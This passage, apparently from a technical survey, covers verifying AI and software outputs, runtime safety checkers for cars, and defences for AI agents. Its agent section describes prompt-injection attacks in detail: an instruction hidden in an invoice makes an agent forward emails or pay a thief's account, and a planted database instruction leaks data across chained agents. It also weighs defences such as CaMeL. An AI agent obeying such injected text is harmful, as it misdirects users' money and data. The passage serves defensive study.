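Anchuri and colleagues ask for less than a full proof and avoid the wait for objections. The provider runs the model and commits to its internal trace, which consists of the activation (the numerical value) of every neuron in the network. The customer then checks one random path through it:

1. The customer picks a random neuron in the last layer. The provider reveals its activation, the activations of the neurons that feed into it, and the weights on those connections.
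2. The customer recomputes the neuron's activation from these numbers and compares it with the revealed one.
3. The customer picks one of the neurons that fed into it and repeats the check, layer by layer, until the path reaches the input.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single neurons at random, but found that the traces of two different models often diverge only in the later layers, so most such checks would pass. A path visits every layer, including those where the traces diverge. Suppose a false trace has 32 layers, and the only faulty neurons are 10% of those in one layer. A random neuron would be faulty about 0.3% of the time, but a random path would include a faulty one about 10% of the time. Fifty independent paths would all miss the fault only about 0.5% of the time.

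This takes the provider milliseconds, whereas a full proof takes minutes. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the test detected every substitution of a model with very different behaviour, so it should also work against a company that secretly makes such a substitution. A quantized copy that behaves almost like the original could be harder to detect, because the argument for the test relies on a substantial difference in behaviour.

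There is no comparable guarantee against a provider who invents a trace. Such a provider could start from the answer it wants and search for activations that make most paths look consistent. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of doing this and all of them failed, but a cleverer attempt might succeed. Revealing activations and weights also exposes parts of the model, so a company that keeps its model secret might refuse to do it.

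*TOPLOC* also uses a model's internal values, but the checker must recompute them. The provider stores a summary of these values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and the checker tests whether its own values are close enough to the summary. In the developers' experiments, this detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms, even across different types of chip. Checking is also faster than generating the text. The test is still approximate, and it suits open models because the checker needs the weights.

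### Comparing the methods

Succinct proofs require the least trust and the most computation. The other methods save computation by trusting a chip maker, relying on people to object to a wrong output, or assuming a limit on what a cheat will try. The table uses the TEE overhead that Allen and colleagues cite, Solberg's times for Qwen2.5-32B, and measurements by Yao and Anchuri, who also helped write the survey.

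| Method | Extra cost | Delay | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | Under 7% for one language model | Almost none | The chip is sound and nobody has attacked the hardware or stolen its keys |
| Succinct proof | 41 to 50 times the work of producing the output | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens, plus 18.8 s to check | Certain mathematical problems are hard, and the checking software and the description of the program are correct |
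| Dispute game | 0.3% for the provider in TAO, plus a full rerun by each challenger | A fixed period for objections, and longer if there is one | An honest party with the input reruns the program and objects in time, and the referee is honest |
| Statistical check of the trace | Milliseconds per output | Almost none | The provider may swap the model but can't forge a convincing trace |

The choice of method depends largely on how soon someone must act on the output. A lender can wait two minutes for a proof, and a benefits agency could allow a month for objections. A car approaching a junction can wait for neither, so of these methods only a TEE or perhaps a statistical check could be fast enough to affect its braking. The carmaker could still record the inputs and, after a crash, produce a proof to help investigators establish whether the approved program issued the command.

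A company could also combine methods, for example by attaching a TEE's attestation to every answer and producing a succinct proof for one in a thousand, chosen at random. On average, proving would then take about 5% as much computation as running the model, and anyone using a stolen attestation key to sign false answers would risk exposure whenever one was selected for proof.

### Models that prove their answers

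All four methods check whether the output came from the stated program and input, not whether it is right. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues instead propose training a model to convince a verifier, through an interactive proof, that its answer is right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that people specify this verifier by hand, and it stays fixed and checks each answer while the model is in use.

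Amit and colleagues tried this with greatest common divisors. Suppose a model says that the largest whole number that divides both 30 and 42 is 6. The verifier can easily check that 6 divides both. To show that no larger number does, the model supplies the equation 3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6. Any number that divides 30 and 42 must also divide the left side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. The model can learn to supply such equations from examples of successful proofs, or from a reward each time the verifier accepts.

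With high probability, a sound verifier rejects a wrong answer to any question, even if the model has a backdoor or the company has swapped it for another. The model may still fail to prove some correct answers, and the user then has to do without them or check them another way.

This approach needs a precise test for whether an answer is correct. Freivalds' test does this for matrix multiplication, since it accepts the correct product of two matrices however the server obtained it, but nobody has a precise test for whether a picture contains a stop sign.

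## Checks between the output and the action

Even when nobody can show that a program's answers are right, engineers can limit the harm from wrong ones by putting a runtime checker between the program and the machinery it controls. The checker tests each output before it takes effect and can replace it with a safe action. It can be much simpler than the program. For example, a checker for a self-driving car only has to keep the car safe, which is easier than driving it well.

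### Simplex

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known design of this kind in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". He explains the idea with two sorting programs in a later summary, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. One program is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but has been proved to sort correctly. The fast program runs first, inside a verified wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. The wrapper then reads through the list once to check the order. If the order is wrong, or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct even when the fast program fails.

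A car needs a different test, because there is usually no quick way to tell whether a steering or braking command is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether the system could still recover after carrying out the command. His design, the Simplex architecture, has three parts:

- A complex controller does the work in normal conditions. Nobody has to verify it.
- A simple, verified controller can bring the system to safety from a known range of situations.
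- A switch looks at each command from the complex controller. If the command might take the system outside that range, the switch rejects it and gives control to the simple controller.

As Crenshaw (2008) wrote in a dissertation that Sha supervised, combining the two algorithms keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses rules from the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

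### One control cycle at a stop sign

Suppose a car's main program issues a new command every tenth of a second. Stickers on a stop sign have caused the program to misclassify the sign, and it commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². The car is travelling at 15 m/s and is 34 m from the stop line.

The checker gets the position of the stop line from a signed map, the car's position from lidar and its speed from the wheels. It doesn't use the camera. It assumes the brakes take 0.2 s to respond and then slow the car by at least 4 m/s². It requires that the car can always stop before the line, even after carrying out the latest command for one more cycle.

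1. The checker predicts the effect of the command. In a tenth of a second the car would cover 1.5 m and reach 15.1 m/s.
2. It adds the distance needed to stop from there, which is 3.0 m while the brakes respond and 28.5 m of braking. The total is 33.0 m, so the car could still stop with about 1 m to spare. The checker lets the command through.
3. In the next cycle the car is 32.5 m from the line, and the main program again asks to accelerate. This time the total is 33.4 m, so the checker rejects the command and brakes. The car stops about 1 m before the line.

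If the checker had waited one more cycle, the car would have stopped almost a metre past the line. The switch therefore has to depend on a prediction, because it is too late to act once the car breaks the rule.

Once the car has stood still for, say, a second, the checker returns control to the main program. Otherwise the car would stay at the junction forever. The same checker could enforce other rules, such as keeping the safe following distance that RSS defines. A main program that works well brakes earlier and more gently, so the checker rarely has to intervene.

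### What the guarantee needs

This checker guarantees that the car won't cross a mapped stop line without stopping, whatever the main program does. The guarantee doesn't cover a crossing guard's sign, which isn't on the map. It also holds only if the checker is correct, its inputs don't fail together with the main program's, and the car has a safe action it can take.

For the checker to be correct, Sha requires that it have the right rule, that faults in the complex software can't corrupt it, and that it always run on time. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system by dividing one computer into two isolated parts. One part ran a neural network under Linux. The other held the checker and the simple controller, and only this part could command the motors.

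Their first machine used a motor to keep a pole balanced upright. The checker calculated an instability index from the angles and speeds of the moving parts. The index is near 0 when the pole is steady and reaches 1 at the edge of the region from which the simple controller should be able to recover. When the index rose above 1, the simple controller took over, and it kept control until the index fell below 0.1 so that the two controllers didn't keep switching. When the researchers gave the pole a strong push, the neural network made it less stable, and the simple controller brought it back.

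The checker looked only at the current state, because each cycle left little time to predict the next one. Nesti and colleagues thought this acceptable because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. They varied the numbers in their model by 5% and found no state that the checker would wrongly treat as recoverable, but they acknowledge that such sampling can't guarantee there are none.

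The second machine was a small rover driving along a corridor. As an obstacle got closer, the checker capped the rover's speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and then ordered a stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the checker ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack, they doubled the neural network's speed commands. The checker reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course. These were demonstrations, so we can't tell from them how often the checker would fail over many runs.

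The rover's inputs were also less independent than they could have been, because the checker used only lidar and the neural network steered by the same readings. A lidar fault could have misled both. The camera served only to recognise a marker at the end of the course. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system with a similar weakness. The system chooses among possible paths and filters out those likely to cause a collision or leave the road, but the filter relies on the system's own object detection. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the filter can approve a path that would hit them.

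A checker may also have no good action left. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a driving system that brakes if none of its possible paths passes the safety check, but notes that braking doesn't carry the same assurance as a checked path. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges that its theory assumes a workable fallback.

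Tests in ordinary conditions may reveal little about how well these checks work. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) added a Simplex switch to a driving system based on a vision-language model. If either of two conditions was met, the switch would have activated a fallback that cut the speed by 40% and disabled lane changes. Neither condition occurred on the benchmark, so the test didn't show how well the fallback worked. The only effect came from separate limits on steering and throttle. A better test introduces faults on purpose. The experiments in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) place an obstacle that the learned part of the system fails to detect, either in the car's own lane, where the checker should brake, or in the next lane, where it shouldn't.

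### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---:|---:|---|
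| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Radar detects her, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the software assumes is static |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 mph | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | The software classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | It treats her as an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around her |
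| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and begins a one-second delay before any emergency action |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | The delay ends, and the software sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The car was losing a little speed before the alert only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. During that second the software was supposed to confirm the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. But the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began, and the car travelled about 19 m during the delay.

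The delay explains only part of the failure, because by the time it began, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its own braking limits. It could brake at up to 7 m/s², but could increase braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it would have needed 1.4 s to reach full braking. The software was also designed not to use full braking to reduce the severity of a crash that full braking couldn't prevent. Uber later changed this.

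Most of the time was lost earlier, in the more than four seconds the software took to recognize an emergency after first detecting the woman. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her movements and had to predict her path again. A simple checker could have avoided some of this confusion, because it doesn't matter much whether an object moving into the lane is a bicycle or a vehicle.

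Volvo, which made the car, had installed something close to such a checker, its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to the two companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems sent braking commands.

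Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17, often because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. But even imperfect emergency braking might have saved her. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving.

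With that system off, the operator was the last check. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including about five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB gave her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as the source of several contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. People who watch a car drive itself for hours are poor runtime checkers, because their attention tends to drift when they rarely have to act.

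### False alarms and missed hazards

Uber's worry was still reasonable. Dangerous commands are rare, so even an accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a fleet makes 10 million approaches to junctions, and the main program is about to do something dangerous in 100 of them. The company can choose between two settings for its checker (all the numbers are invented):

| Setting | Share of hazards caught | False alarms per safe approach | Hazards caught | Needless stops |
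|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lenient | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 90 | about 1,000 |
| Strict | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 99 | about 10,000 |

About 8% of stops are for a real hazard with the lenient setting, compared with about 1% with the strict one. The strict setting catches nine more hazards and causes 9,000 more needless stops. If more than one needless stop in 1,000 leads to a crash as serious as the ones the checker prevents, for instance because a lorry runs into the back of the car, the strict setting does more harm than good. If the figure is one in 100,000, the strict setting is clearly safer, though passengers may complain about the extra stops.

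Nesti and colleagues faced the same choice with their rover. They kept its side zones small because the corridor was only about 2 m wide, and larger zones would have caused many false stops.

Waiting for a second reading can remove false alarms that last only an instant, but it also uses up braking distance. A better sensor can reduce both kinds of error. Engineers can also make false alarms less disruptive. The rover's checker first limited the speed and ordered a stop only at close range, so many mistakes would have delayed the rover only slightly. A car could likewise brake gently at the first sign of a hazard and brake hard once the detection is more certain. Uber's software instead withheld emergency braking until the detection was certain.

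Needless stops can also prevent the car from reaching its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing filters focus mainly on avoiding collisions and staying on the road, not on whether the car can still complete its journey.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco crossed against the signal and stopped in traffic, according to Koopman (2024). A car with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then drove forward again to pull over, with her trapped underneath.

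Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to review the crash. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* says Exponent found that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision. But Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* says she then fell out of the lidar's view. The software mistook the frontal impact for a side collision, and the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at 7.7 mph on its way to the kerb. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but it had misjudged its position.

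According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the car either stayed where it was or pulled over after a collision, depending on where the impact occurred, how severe it seemed and who else was involved. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump from the side because it gets the car out of traffic. In this crash, the car had already stopped, and the safe action was to stay there. The software chose to pull over because its choice of fallback depended on its faulty judgement about the collision.

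A safer rule would keep the car stationary after any collision unless the car had good evidence that nobody was underneath or close by. Failing to detect anyone shouldn't count as such evidence, because the sensors may not cover that area. This rule would sometimes leave a car blocking an ambulance, and it could be deadly on a railway crossing, so engineers would need to plan exceptions and should have to justify each one. A person could also look at the camera images before the car moves.

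The recall covered software in 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA. Exponent's report establishes how the software failed, but Koopman notes that Cruise's safety engineering practices were outside its scope. The report is therefore less useful for understanding how Cruise came to deploy this fallback.

### Getting the command to the brakes

Another device can bypass the checker if it can send its own commands to the brakes. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek used the mobile phone network to break into a Jeep Cherokee's entertainment system. From there they could send messages on the car's internal network and interfere with its steering, brakes and transmission. Messages on this kind of network carry no proof of who sent them, so the brake controller couldn't distinguish a forged command from a real one. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

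Carmakers can fix this with message authentication codes, the tags that also protect a web page on its way to a browser. The checker and the brake controller share a key, and the brake controller ignores any command whose tag is wrong. Each message also needs a counter, or an attacker could record a genuine command to release the brakes and send it again later. The tag must be short because messages inside cars are short. With a 24-bit tag, a random guess has about one chance in 17 million of passing.

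If only the checker has the key, neither the main program nor an intruder in the entertainment system can bypass the checker. But an intruder who takes over the checker can still send valid commands. Authentication also can't stop someone from blocking messages, so the brake controller needs a safe response when messages stop arriving.

Even a genuine command may not have the intended effect if the brake pads are worn. EVKX's *The Automated-Driving Software Stack* suggests using a monitor to compare the commanded motion with the car's actual motion. If the program commands 4 m/s² of braking and the car achieves only 2.5 m/s², the car needs 45 m to stop from 15 m/s, not 28 m. The checker at the stop sign should then use 2.5 m/s² in its rule and start braking sooner.

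## AI agents that act on instructions in plain language

An AI agent's program doesn't exist until somebody makes a request, so nobody can test and sign it in advance, the way a carmaker can test its driving program and sign each update. The agent's language model turns the request into a plan, which is a series of calls to tools such as an email search or a bank transfer, and it often changes the plan as results come in. The plan can differ each time, and nobody has reviewed it. A hash or an attestation can identify the model and the software around it, but can't show what the agent will do with a particular request.

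### Paying the builder

Suppose Maria owes Harris Building $4,800 for a new roof. She tells her agent, "Pay the invoice from my builder." Several people could interfere between her wish and the payment:

| Step | What happens | Who could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Maria wants to pay what she owes | A builder who has misled her about the price |
| Request | She types one sentence, without an amount or an account number | Anyone holding her unlocked phone |
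| Plan | The model decides to search her email, read the invoice and pay it | Whoever trained the model, or supplied a tool with a misleading description |
| Retrieved text | The agent opens an email and the attached invoice | Anyone who can send Maria an email |
| Tool call | The agent fills in the account number and the amount | Anyone who corrupted an earlier step, or who runs the payment tool |
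| Payment | The bank moves the money | A thief with the agent's bank login |

The retrieved text is the easiest target, since an attacker needs only Maria's email address. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) uses a similar invoice to distinguish two kinds of attack. An attack on control flow changes which actions the agent takes or their order. For example, an instruction hidden in the invoice might make the agent also forward Maria's emails to a stranger. In an attack on data flow, the invoice might contain no instruction, only the attacker's account number in place of the builder's. The agent then does what Maria asked, in the right order, but pays the wrong person.

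### Why models mix up data and instructions

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input to make it depart from its task. It is indirect if the instructions arrive in material the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) traces the weakness to software joining the user's trusted request and the untrusted text into a single stream of tokens. Willison, a programmer, named the problem after SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

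SQL injection can happen when a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command. If the visitor types a surname followed by another command, the database may run that command too. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. A language model has no such separate input. It receives both Maria's sentence and the builder's email as text, and nobody knows a reliable way to make it obey the sentence and only read the email.

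Developers can mark untrusted text, run a second model that looks for attacks, or train models to resist injected instructions. These defences stop many attacks, but Willison considers blocking even 99% of attacks a failing grade in security, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

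### CaMeL

CaMeL is a design that limits what an injected instruction can do even if it fools a model. Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two language models, a privileged one that plans and a quarantined one that reads untrusted text. For Maria's request, the privileged model might write this short program:

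```
email = find_email(sender="Harris Building", topic="invoice")
bill  = read_without_tools(email, "account number and amount")
pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

CaMeL then works as follows:

1. The privileged model writes the program from Maria's request and the descriptions of the tools. It hasn't seen the email and never will.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, runs the program line by line.
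3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an account number and an amount. It has no tools. If the email contains an order to forward Maria's messages, the order has no effect, because the program has no forwarding step.
4. The interpreter attaches labels to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. Anything computed from the email inherits the email's labels.
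5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against rules that people have written for that tool. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks Maria.

Steps 1 to 3, which were already in Willison's earlier design, protect the control flow. CaMeL adds steps 4 and 5, which protect the data flow. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a suitable rule for payments, that neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted text. This rule blocks payment to the thief's account.

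But it also stops the real invoice, because the builder's account number and price come from an email too. Maria could approve the payment herself, but people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. A better program would take the account number from the payees she has saved at her bank and use the email only for the amount. Her rules could then allow an amount from an email if it is below $5,000. This would stop the thief, though the builder could still overcharge her by $150.

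An outsider can also influence a choice that the plan already contains. If Maria says "pay it if it's under $1,000, otherwise ask me", the text of the invoice determines which branch the program takes. The quarantined model can still be fooled, too. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* points out that a reply drafted by such a model may contain whatever an attacker wants, including new injections aimed at the user's colleagues. CaMeL's trusted base therefore includes the interpreter, the labels and the rules. It also includes the privileged model's reading of the request, because nothing in CaMeL checks that the plan is what Maria meant.

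### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary office, banking, messaging and travel tasks and a set of attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

Other studies have confirmed CaMeL's security but found a larger drop in the tasks it completes. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. In tests by Nikolaou and colleagues, it completed 49 with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In *ATrust* (2026), which used the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, CaMeL again stopped every attack, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell by 33.79 percentage points. Both *SecureClaw* and *ATrust* present rival systems, and *SecureClaw*'s comparison required adapting CaMeL's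 code, so their figures may be somewhat unfavourable to CaMeL.

CaMeL completes fewer tasks partly because the privileged model has to write code that handles the result of, say, an email search without knowing what the result looks like. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, added descriptions of what each tool returns and switched off all the rules about data. On a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents, CaMeL still completed 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks on average across five models. The gap was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so it may shrink as models improve.

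The rules about data further reduce the number of tasks an agent can complete. Girrens and Wang built a system that also fixes its plan in advance, and it completed 53.0% of AgentDojo's tasks without such rules but 29.0% with them. The score fell mainly because many legitimate tasks, like Maria's payment, use outside data in an important action. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports the same pattern in messaging tasks, where another system completed 15 of 21 without the rules and 8 with them, and CaMeL completed 7. A stronger model can sometimes find a permitted route, such as using the saved payees, but if the account number appears only in the email, the rule will block the payment however capable the model is.

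### Later designs

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents call other agents. Suppose one of Maria's agents reads email, another makes payments, and a third coordinates them. The coordinator treats the email as untrusted, but it may copy some of its text into a request to the payment agent, which trusts that request as an instruction from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, and an instruction hidden in a database made the last agent email the summary to an outsider as well.

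Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives the agents one channel for instructions and another for data, much as programmers did for databases. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. The change lowered performance on the professional tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that tests with a fixed set of attacks give little evidence of how a model would handle an attacker who adapts to it.

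An agent with memory has a similar problem. It may store a false invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday, when Maria says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". Girrens and Wang's system stores the invoice with its labels attached and shows the planner only a description of it.

CaMeL checks each tool call before it happens, so it may detect a forbidden step only after most of the task is done, and it has no natural way to detect a missing one. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software turns the plan into a diagram of every order in which its steps could occur and searches it for a path that breaks a rule, such as a payment without an earlier confirmation. If it finds one, the planner receives that path and tries to repair the plan. This early check could reproduce 22 of the 28 CaMeL rules about trusted sources. The other six depended at least partly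 on facts available only during the run, so CaMeL still has to check them then.

Plans fixed in advance are poorly suited to tasks such as debugging, where an agent must decide what to try next from the result of the last attempt. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) let one agent read everything and pass short hints to a second agent, which takes the actions. They screen each hint with a separate detector and limit its length, on the assumption that an attack on a strong model needs a long text. These measures may block hidden instructions, but a false account number is short enough to fit in a hint.

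Other designs allow a few attacks to succeed. *Kairos* (2026) reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7% while completing 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about the same as the undefended agent's 82.7%. A 2.7% rate is acceptable for an agent that sorts photographs but too high for one that can empty a bank account, and an attacker who studied the defence might succeed more often than the benchmark's attacks did. *APPA* (2026) instead tries to make strict rules less of a hindrance. When a check fails, the agent receives a list of permitted remedies, such as getting authority for that single call.

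### Signed mandates

All these defences run on Maria's side. Her bank and builder see only an order that some software sent in her name, not her conversation with the agent.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. If the customer is present, the merchant signs a record of the contents and price of the purchase, and the customer signs the same record to approve the purchase. If the customer will be absent, they sign a mandate beforehand that sets out what the agent may buy and under what conditions. Another mandate shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

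In early 2026 Mastercard and Google released Verifiable Intent, an open standard that ties an agent's purchase to a person's authorisation. According to *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026), the standard cryptographically binds the amount, merchant and time window. It also carries the person's open-ended instructions, but without any claim that cryptography can enforce them.

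For Maria's roof, a chain of signatures could work like this:

1. Her bank signs a statement that a particular public key belongs to her.
2. Maria signs a mandate that names Harris Building, sets a limit of $5,000, expires on 31 October and includes her agent's public key.
3. The agent signs an order for $4,800 with its own private key.

Harris Building, or the company that handles its payments, can check all three signatures and confirm that the order is within the limits. Somebody must also keep a record of used mandates, or the agent could submit the same one twice. If Maria denies authorising the payment, the mandate is strong evidence that somebody with her key did.

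The builder can't tell from the signatures whether Maria understood what she signed. Suppose a thief emails her agent a false invoice with a new account number, the agent copies that number into the mandate, and she signs it. Every later check will succeed. The mandate protects her only if she notices the wrong number, or if the agent takes the number from a source the thief can't alter.

### Whether anyone can verify intent

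Bhatia and Neuman think the name "Verifiable Intent" is misleading. They distinguish whether an action follows the rules from whether it does what the user wanted. A computer can answer the first question with a definite yes or no, both before and after the action. They argue that it can only estimate the answer to the second, because intent has no formal definition and nobody can observe the user's state of mind. Asking users afterwards doesn't settle whether the action matched their intent, because people judge a decision partly by its outcome and accept results they didn't quite want.

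They would therefore have a system report a pass or fail for the rules and a separate score, presented as uncertain, for how well the action matches the user's intent. The score an action needs would depend mainly on how hard the action is to undo, so a transfer to a stranger's account would need a higher score than a draft email.

The best reply is to accept the distinction and put as much of the intent as possible into the rules. Part of the argument for this comes from *Intent-Driven Computing* (McCann, 2026). No general method can decide for every possible program whether it will stay within a spending limit, but software can always decide whether one proposed payment does, because the payment is a short record with a recipient and an amount. (McCann, who works for a company that builds such a system, calls this record an "intent", but it describes what the program proposes to do, not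 what the person wants.) If Maria has confirmed the builder's account, the highest price and the date, an agent acting under that mandate can do her little financial harm. She could make anything that remains uncertain, such as whether the roof is finished, a further condition for the agent, or check it herself.

This works less well for "find me a nice flat", because a mandate can capture few of the things that make a flat nice. Bhatia and Neuman's score might help there, but they admit that nobody knows how to calibrate it. A score of 90% should mean that nine out of ten such actions match what the user wanted, but checking that would require facts they say nobody can observe. They also seem to overstate how hard it is to tell what the user wanted in simple cases. If Maria says the next day that she has never heard of the person who received her $4,800, that is about the best evidence of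 her intent anyone could get.

Much of the dispute is about the word "verified", and "verified authorisation" would more accurately describe what the signatures establish. The difference matters because a bank that believes it has verified Maria's intent has a reason to refuse her a refund.

Bhatia and Neuman's other main complaint is that even a perfect check can cause harm by stopping an agent in the middle of a task. In their example, an agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, and then the letting agency's agent demands the tenant's full bank history and biometric identification. A security check correctly stops the process, and the tenant loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated, or decided to hand over the data. Bhatia and Neuman propose that each permission include its own remedy, such as cancelling a pending charge, and that the system consult the user before stopping if the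 loss can't be undone. Runtime checkers for cars also need a safe action, because stopping isn't always safe.

### What the agent is connected to

Rules and signatures also depend on operators knowing what their agent can reach. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, had let its models reach three real organisations. The people who ran these evaluations were mistaken about what their system was connected to. A test of dangerous abilities is acceptable only if the model's actions can't affect anyone outside the test.

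The same mistake is possible with Maria's agent. Suppose its developers test it by telling it to pay a hundred invented invoices. They believe it is connected to a practice version of the bank, but somebody has left a real login in the settings. The agent can follow its instructions exactly and keep every payment within its limits, and real money will still leave the account. Reviewing the plan wouldn't reveal the fault, because the plan is the same whether the agent is connected to the real bank or the practice version.

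The developers need to test the connection itself. Before each run, a separate program could try to reach an outside address from inside the test system and cancel the run if it succeeds. The network could also block all connections except those explicitly allowed, so that a forgotten setting would make the test fail instead of giving the agent outside access. Whoever controls that block should work from a list of what the test needs, and the agent should not be able to change the block.

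## Judging the whole pipeline: evidence and cost

Suppose a carmaker has evidence about every link in its pipeline. On at most 0.1% of approaches to a stop sign, the program's rule differs from what people want. The sensors mislead the program on at most 0.1%, the car computes the wrong output on at most 0.1%, and the brakes fail to carry out the output on at most 0.1%. (These figures are invented.)

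The car then gets a stop sign wrong on at most 0.4% of approaches, which is the sum of the four links' failure rates. It goes wrong only if at least one link fails, and the sum counts every approach where that happens. If two links fail on the same approach, the sum counts it twice, so it can be too high but never too low. This limit, called the union bound, holds whether or not the failures are independent. With independent failures the figure would be 0.3994%, and if all four links always failed together it would be 0.1%. Independence matters much more for backups, such as three sensors that vote.

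Even 0.4% would be a terrible record, since a car that meets 20 stop signs a day would get one wrong about every 12 days. The bound also holds only if the list of links is complete. If the car sometimes asks a remote worker for help, and that worker's wrong answers cause errors on another 2% of approaches, the bound rises to 2.4%. The carmaker could study the original four links closely and still not discover this fifth one.

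The guarantees must also fit together. Suppose the program provably stops the car before the line if the camera detects the sign from at least 35 m away, but the camera's maker guarantees detection only from 25 m. A car travelling at 15 m/s with the brakes from the earlier example needs about 31 m to stop, so it can overrun the line even when both guarantees hold.

### Checking the result at the end

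*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a network at MIT that used a checksum to check each packet of data as it passed from one machine to the next. Programmers therefore assumed that files arrived intact. But one gateway, a computer that joined two parts of the network, swapped two bytes about once in every million while copying data inside its memory. The swap happened after one check and before the next, so no checksum revealed it. The fault gradually damaged the source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

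Saltzer and colleagues argue that only the programs at the two ends can fully check a file transfer. The sender can compute a checksum from the file on its disk, and the recipient can recompute it after saving the file. This catches the gateway's fault, a bad disk, and faults nobody has thought of. Checks along the way still help by catching common errors early, but they can't replace the final one.

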